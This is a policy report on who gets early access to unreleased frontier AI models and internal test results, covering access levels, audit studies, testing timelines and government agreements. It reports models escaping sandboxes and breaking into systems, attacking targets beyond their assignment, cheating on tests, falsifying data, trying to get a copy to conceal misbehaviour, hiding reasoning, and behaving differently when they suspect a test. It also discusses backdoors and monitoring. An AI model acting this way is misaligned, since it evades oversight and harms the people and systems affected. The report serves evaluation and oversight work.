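# Who gets to see unreleased AI models and their internal test results

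## What is scarce and who holds it

The developers, or labs, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, have each new model for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time they test the model, use it in their own research and record what goes wrong. A few government testing bodies, research groups and selected business partners also get early access. Everyone else depends on what the developer publishes and what those outsiders are allowed to report. Who gets access, on what terms and in what order has become a subject of AI policy.

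Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it judged the model good enough at finding security flaws to make large cyberattacks more likely. Twelve US technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, received it under a programme called Project Glasswing, as did another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers, tested it independently and published the results. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, had tried an early version for a limited period in March. Most of Europe was left out. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed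 that it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. A question about whether the European Commission's AI Office had access went unanswered.

The list changed with the next versions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September after more than three months of negotiation, which White House restrictions on foreign access had complicated, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Britain's AISI reportedly did not get it either, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026).

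### The unreleased model and the developer's own results

Outsiders want access to unreleased models, so they can test them, and to developers' internal evaluation results (unpublished tests, monitoring records and incident logs). An evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its evidence) can have one without the other. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Another evaluator might have an early copy of a model but not know how the company trained it.

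Once a model is released, outsiders can use it, but its internal test results remain scarce. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing unreleased models, which only or almost only the developer can use, from internally deployed models, which do privileged work inside the company such as AI research, model evaluation or upkeep of core infrastructure. A model on public sale can still do that privileged work, and only the company knows how much autonomy it has there and what controls surround it.

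Waiting for the public version is a poor substitute for early access, partly because it often differs from the unreleased one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a copy of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable pre-release model, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A day earlier it had disclosed that another unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its benchmark results on GitHub. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* pointed out that the public never had any of these versions. An evaluator with an ordinary account could not have predicted the behaviour by testing the public models. Developers concede this in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving biosecurity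 and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safety mitigations. It also describes giving several organisations direct access to the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, because a model's deliberate underperformance on a test may show up only there.

The developer's own records also matter because a test score can mislead an evaluator who does not know how the model was made. If a company has trained a model's reasoning to look tidy, reading that reasoning for signs of deception is much less informative, and prompting the model will not reveal the training. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 therefore included an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers raised its confidence that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. In its later work on four companies, METR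 again relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained reasoning to look legible. METR took these statements largely on trust, but without them it would not have known which assumption it was making.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny puts some pressure on companies to fix visible problems with released products, and that internal deployment removes this pressure entirely. It adds that internal use affects later releases, since companies use their best models to build the next ones. "Entirely" is too strong, because OpenAI did disclose the July incidents, but outsiders learned of them when OpenAI chose to tell them, after the models had already gotten loose.

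### How far ahead the internal models are

METR has had a better view of unreleased models than any other outside group that reports in public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information on capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR's summary does not quantify the gap between those models and the public ones, and METR wrote that it had avoided inviting salient comparisons between the companies. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made one highly robust. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR credits the depth of access for letting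 it state this limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

Buck and Anders guessed in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the safety group Redwood Research, that a job at a frontier company would tell a well-connected outside researcher about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They noted that OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the approach behind its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Competition had since pushed companies to release sooner, so they expected the lead to shrink at first, then grow again if one company got far enough ahead to stop worrying about rivals. The estimate is one researcher's median guess, though company staff he asked gave similar answers.

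METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic offers firmer evidence, though only for one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR learned of three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, so Model 2 was at least three months old when METR published. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, and a doubling in reported productivity doesn't mean that capability doubled.

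The same study shows how leaving out internal models affects an estimate of progress. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model estimated that the company's capability growth had recently sped up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR included the unreleased models and got 1.9, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes both numbers. Adding the internal models changed the shape of the curve more than the average. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader with only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, but that argument fails once the internal models are plotted.

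Whether the gap in access widens depends on what companies do with models that can carry out research themselves. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One interviewee described a middle course in which a company keeps its largest model internal and sells cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs).

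### Who wants access, and what for

Developers want outside confirmation of their safety claims while keeping control of the secrets involved. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to guard against blind spots and build public trust, and it requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval. A respectable outside opinion also has commercial value. Anthropic gave METR access to its data while preparing to sell shares to the public.

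Governments want to know what a model can do before other people use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests mainly for capabilities that bear on national security, such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Britain's AISI does similar work and passes the results to the government. By the time it published its findings on Mythos Preview, the UK's AI minister had said that the institute had already acted on them. The EU AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, so it needs evidence it can use against a company as well as evidence about a model, which makes companies less comfortable giving it access.

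METR says its aim is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as a project within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. METR also works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. All three rely on early access for their research, and losing it would hurt them more than it would hurt any developer.

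Commercial evaluators sell their skill. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, Palo Alto Networks, which sells cyber defences, had early use of Mythos and two other recent models and reported that three weeks of analysis with them matched a year of manual penetration testing. That finding is useful, but it is also good advertising for the firm. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. METR takes no payment but accepts access and free model usage from the companies. It could hardly do its work otherwise, but this means it still depends on the companies it assesses for what it needs most.

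### Evaluation, verification and audit

News reports use these words interchangeably, but the differences affect what an outsider can claim afterwards. An evaluation measures a model. For example, METR estimated that Mythos Preview had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. That estimate is shaky because only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were that long.

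Verification means checking whether a developer's claim is true. In November 2026, METR checked part of Anthropic's August risk report against a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not have judged that second point from the published text alone.

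An audit is broader and covers the whole company, including how it uses models internally, guards them against theft and makes decisions about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. According to the paper, most outside assessment falls well short of this because it relies on public information and publicly available products. The definition is the clearest available, although several of the listed contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so the paper is partly a proposal for their own line of work.

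In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before release. It saw several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen tasks). It never saw the final version, which had a longer context window and solved problems better. Many people called this work an audit. METR later objected that the tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, that it had no right to share the findings with outsiders, and that there was no formal expectation that the tests would affect release.

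Critics complained in 2024 that AI companies hardly used outside evaluators, and could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model before release, Google DeepMind with AISI. That was slightly unfair, since Google had also given some outside groups several weeks with an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But METR's own list of model evaluations supports the general complaint, with no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. Partnerships have since become routine. Developers were involved in 12 of the 15 reports on the list, and the other three cover models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone could download.

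### Why access stays scarce

Developers most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for limiting access. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from its November report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about helping others go faster is a safety argument, and possibly a good one, but it would justify the same cuts as the commercial argument, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided the matter. Buck and Anders doubt that companies hold many technical secrets that bear on safety, except in how they train a model's character and how that training combines with the rest of training.

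Security is another reason to limit access. Each additional holder of a powerful model gives someone another chance to steal or misuse it. The versions most useful to testers have their safeguards off, which also makes them the most dangerous to share. Anthropic's whole case for restricting Mythos Preview was that defenders should have time to patch their systems before attackers had anything similar.

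Expert time is also scarce. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, about 15 staff interviews and frequent meetings with two of the company's best-informed researchers on the question. Barnes said in September 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026). The companies compete for the same experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* listed economists and philosophers who had recently left academic posts for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a professor's median salary. Computing capacity is short too. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that this shortage, as well as the cyber risk, probably shaped the decision to limit Mythos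 to selected partners. The evidence, that OpenAI closed its video service Sora to free up chips and that Anthropic's own uptime slipped, is circumstantial.

Release schedules further limit the time evaluators have. A developer under competitive pressure has little reason to hold a finished model for an evaluator, so the evaluator gets a limited window, as METR did with Mythos Preview. Governments have begun to set the schedule as well. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. METR responded to the scheduling problem by designing its 2026 exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, whether or not they were about to launch a product.

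## Degrees of access and what each lets an evaluator find

How much an evaluator can learn from an unreleased model depends on the access the company allows. Usually the company provides an API, which lets the evaluator's software send inputs to the model and collect its outputs. An evaluator with only this has black-box access. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal computations or weights, and grey-box access covers partial arrangements in between. These labels are coarse, since two evaluators may both have black-box access while one reads the model's private reasoning and the other sees only final answers. It is therefore easier to understand what access lets an evaluator find by adding one thing at a time.

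### What each addition makes answerable

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can get good evidence that it will do a particular thing when asked, but much weaker evidence that it won't. According to Anthropic, an outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed test environment) and read files outside, which the partner could observe without access to the model's weights. When a model doesn't do something, the evaluator has tried only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to its ability. Testers of the public Claude Fable 5 ran into a clear case of this second problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recounts that Anthropic's safeguards refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5.

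Access to word probabilities lets an evaluator calculate how often a model would give a particular rare reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every candidate token a probability before choosing. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can run the model over that reply once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the figure. This works only for replies the evaluator has thought to write down. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the probabilities also reduce the noise in ordinary capability estimates, so evaluators need fewer runs.

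An evaluator who can read a model's chain of thought can investigate why it did something and whether it suspected a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment. In a set of runs likely to tempt it out of bounds, Astra considered the limits of the assignment in its reasoning every time, and still often crossed them. An evaluator who saw only its actions might have thought it had misread the rules. Its reasoning also often mentioned that it might be in a simulation, so AISI could not tell whether it would do the same to a real project.

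This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested how well its models can follow odd instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in alternating upper and lower case. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model that can do this on request could in principle do it unasked, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a hard task.

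Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them. A version without that training, which evaluators usually call "helpful-only", lets them test what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Without such a version, an evaluator can easily mistake a refusal for an inability. METR (2026) had one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called "railfree", alongside the final model. Checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training, help evaluators find out when an ability or a bad habit appeared.

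Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator find more, because safety training can teach a model not to show a behaviour without removing the underlying capability. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can try to bring the behaviour back, which gives a more reliable upper limit on dangerous capability than prompting does. This access matters most for models whose weights anyone can download or that customers can fine-tune, since those users can do the same thing.

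Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. An evaluator with access to them can investigate whether the model represents something it does not write down, such as that the scenario it has been given is fake. Internal access also helps evaluators look for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Someone who does not know the trigger can send prompts for months without hitting it, even though the behaviour is stored in the weights.

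With access to the training data, an evaluator can determine whether a model ever had the chance to learn something, whether the company's filters removed dangerous material, and whether test questions leaked into training and inflated the score. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given evaluators more than general descriptions of its training data, such as lists of excluded topics.

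Access to documents and staff lets evaluators learn about the company as well as the model. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation can depend on this access. As with Mythos Preview, METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model could complete half the time. Sol cheated on the tests more than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the cheated runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models.

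OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, but said a later model with a cleaner record might worry it more, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It added that testing before release cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to the company's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most third-party evaluations have not included developers' live internal systems. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, are supposed to fill this gap.

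### Three Access Levels and the EU Code

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term concretely. It recognises three standards that a company might use to meet the requirement, and Charnock and colleagues proposed an Access Level for each.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
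|---|---|---|---|
| Matching standard in the Code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" processes |
| Model access | Black-box, with chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and filters the evaluator can switch off | Adds word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and the filters themselves |
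| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, assertions about internal tests | Adds the methods behind internal tests, tool configurations and sampling settings | Adds full internal test reports and transcripts, contents of datasets, filter thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
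| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

A higher level of access does not always reveal more. Chain of thought and helpful-only versions are at the bottom because companies already provide them, and word probabilities are higher partly because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and design. The mapping to the Code is the paper's own interpretation, and the paper warns that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" is not necessarily enough to comply. It relies on published reports to judge what companies currently provide, so it may miss private arrangements.

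The paper describes Level 1 as giving evaluators minimal time, yet that level requires 20 business days, more than nearly all of them have had. By that measure, most testing before release has not reached the lowest level. At the highest level, the paper found no case as of January 2026 of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed commercial model. It describes Level 2 as clearly within companies' reach.

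Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They give the example of a backdoor, which a black-box evaluator will struggle to find even with the full training dataset. But they accept that word probabilities can partly make up for a short testing window. Researchers can measure how much one kind of access makes up for another, at least in simulation.

### Trading access for queries

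Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power. For each audit they trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what the auditor wants to know from whatever the auditor can see. They used the size of the probe as the measure of computing power. They trained probes for every combination of settings on a grid, using 64 different random seeds for each, and scored them on cases not used in training.

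The results can be pictured on a chart with queries on one axis and access on the other, where a level curve joins the points at which the audit does equally well. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, but where it runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

One audit measured how differently classifiers treat two groups. The gap is |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the classifier's prediction and A marks the group. A model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. They then used probes to estimate the gap in unfamiliar classifiers from 4 to 100 queries. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to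 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. Looking inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so anyone who collects enough outputs can estimate it without seeing inside the classifier.

In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's input with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more classifiers for this audit and made the cheating hard to spot by substituting the nearest input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the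 probe. On average, seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. Those inputs had raw scores close to zero, so an auditor who could see the raw score caught nearly all of the cheating.

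The lie-detection audit used real language models: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The models answered whether simple statements were true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and in some conversations they had hidden instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and was trained on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts.

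Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised auditors' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 for auditors without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 for auditors with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.98.

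The exchange rate between transcripts and the hidden layer varied widely between models. These are the mean scores with the largest probes:

| Model | 100 transcripts, word probabilities | 3,000 transcripts, word probabilities | 100 transcripts, word probabilities and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
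| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

On Gemma, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scores 0.930. If the company refuses to expose the layer but provides 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities, the auditor scores 0.932, so the layer is worth about a thirtyfold increase in data. The layer is worth less on Mistral, where 1,000 transcripts (0.856) are enough to match it. Replacing the layer with 3,000 transcripts leaves the auditor slightly worse off on Llama and much worse off on Qwen. An auditor negotiating access to a model nobody has studied would not know which of these cases applied.

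These results are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on other kinds, the average score with full access and the most training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In some of the new lies, the model picked a wrong multiple-choice answer because the user had mentioned harmful plans. On those, the probes did no better than chance for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data made hidden-layer probes slightly worse at detecting other kinds of lies, probably because they fitted the training lies too closely.

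These numbers may not hold for a frontier model. The audits are simulations in which the researchers know the right answers, while a real auditor would need replies already labelled as lies or honest. The classifiers take only five inputs and have three small hidden layers. The scores are also lower bounds, since a better method might do more with the same resources, and I expect the bound for lie detection to be loose.

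The probe receives each reply as little more than a scrambled word count, so it cannot determine whether Bishkek is a city. An auditor with an encyclopedia would catch most of these lies from the text alone. The hidden layer looks so valuable partly because the probe gets so little from the text. But auditors can't look up the answers to catch the lies that worry evaluators most, such as a model misreporting its own intentions. The finding about computing power is also limited to the size of the probe, and does not cover how much computing an evaluator needs to run a frontier model through long tasks.

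Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their results support this for fairness audits, where a regulator could reasonably accept more queries in place of internal access, but not for manipulation, where no number of yes-or-no answers helped.

### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that a model that can deceive and can tell when someone is evaluating it may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have speculated in their reasoning that they were in a test.

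Apollo's best evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested comes from its work with OpenAI on the reasoning model o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations, it found signs of this unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in words in 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo concludes from this that evaluators should get access to the chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning and versions with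 reduced safeguards. If a company can suppress test awareness in its own testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

Apollo has an interest in the answer because it would use this access itself. The o3 experiment also supports white-box access less than it appears to, because editing a model's written reasoning requires more than ordinary black-box access but does not require activations. The evidence that does depend on activations comes from Anthropic's own staff. Still, there is a strong case that outsiders should be able to use whatever methods the company used, because otherwise they cannot check its result.

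The broader claim dates from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and co-authors, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Later evidence is mixed, but two studies support it. In a 2025 auditing game cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, but a team with only API access did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model served.

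*AuditBench* (2026), by contrast, found that the most successful tools were black-box ones. It measured how often an AI investigator could identify hidden behaviours planted in models when given different tools. The best tools helped the investigator question the model. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, made almost no difference on another, and never beat the best black-box tools.

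These results are compatible because internal access can expose things that prompting misses even though the tools for reading a model's internals are still unreliable. The lie-detection probes, for example, failed on unfamiliar lies. With current tools, an evaluator given a model's activations would be more likely to find a hidden behaviour but could not reliably rule one out.

### Days before release

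None of this access helps much if an evaluator has no time to use it. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen used Claude to search for them and checked a sample by hand. The figures in the table come from that list, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from OpenAI's system card.

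| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
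| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
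| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days, 2 of them with chain of thought |

Only the access period for GPT-5 comes close to the Code's figure. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release on 7 August, and shared preliminary results after about three weeks. The 2026 entries are all eight days or shorter, but the table is not enough to establish a downward trend, because the evaluators differ from row to row and many companies disclose nothing. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists everything OpenAI provided but gives no number of days.

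Short access windows limit what evaluators are willing to conclude. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in the last days of January 2026, decided that designing the experiments it needed would take too long, and gave no formal assessment. Apollo did test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Apollo also could not compare Astra's test awareness with that of Sol, the model Astra replaced, because it had never had access to Sol's chain of thought, so it used GPT-5.5 for the comparison instead.

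More time can help with this, since an evaluator can build more realistic tests and rerun the ones that fail. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model may change during a four-week evaluation, so that the evaluator ends up testing a version the company never releases. Last-minute changes cause trouble even in short evaluations. Before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's cyber safeguards and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

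## How governments compete for the first look at new models

Neither the United States nor Britain has a law requiring developers to submit models for government testing before release, so CAISI and AISI depend on voluntary agreements with developers for early access. In September 2026 the White House stepped in to decide which government should go first.

### Access by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute. The memoranda were not legally binding, according to Jackson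 (2024), *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In return for access, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work on its recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's directives. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

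The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A government tester may know how a particular weapon works or which attacks a foreign intelligence service uses, and can't type that into an ordinary company account without revealing the secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* made a related argument for setting up AISI, saying that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive knowledge. Companies' inability to run these tests themselves also gives them a reason to cooperate.

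By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. The number is hard to interpret because NIST did not list the models or the length of the tests, and CAISI also assesses models after release.

According to NIST's statement, CAISI can use its findings to share information, encourage companies to improve their products voluntarily, and keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. The statement does not mention blocking a release or informing the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for no public transparency about testing and didn't cover every frontier company. The UK's AISI has no power to block a release. In 2024, Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco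 branch* reported that the institute did not formally label systems safe or unsafe. AISI does publish many of its results.

CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that Congress had been asking why since August. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, so the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money than the $10 million a year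 it gets now, which is about an eighth of AISI's budget.

### Executive Order 14409

The agreements did not settle which models the government should see first or who should get them next. President Trump tried to settle both questions for models with strong hacking abilities in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House published on 2 June 2026.

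Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director bases this decision on a classified benchmark of cyber capability that several agencies build. A developer can ask for the decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public. The government also helps the developer choose those partners.

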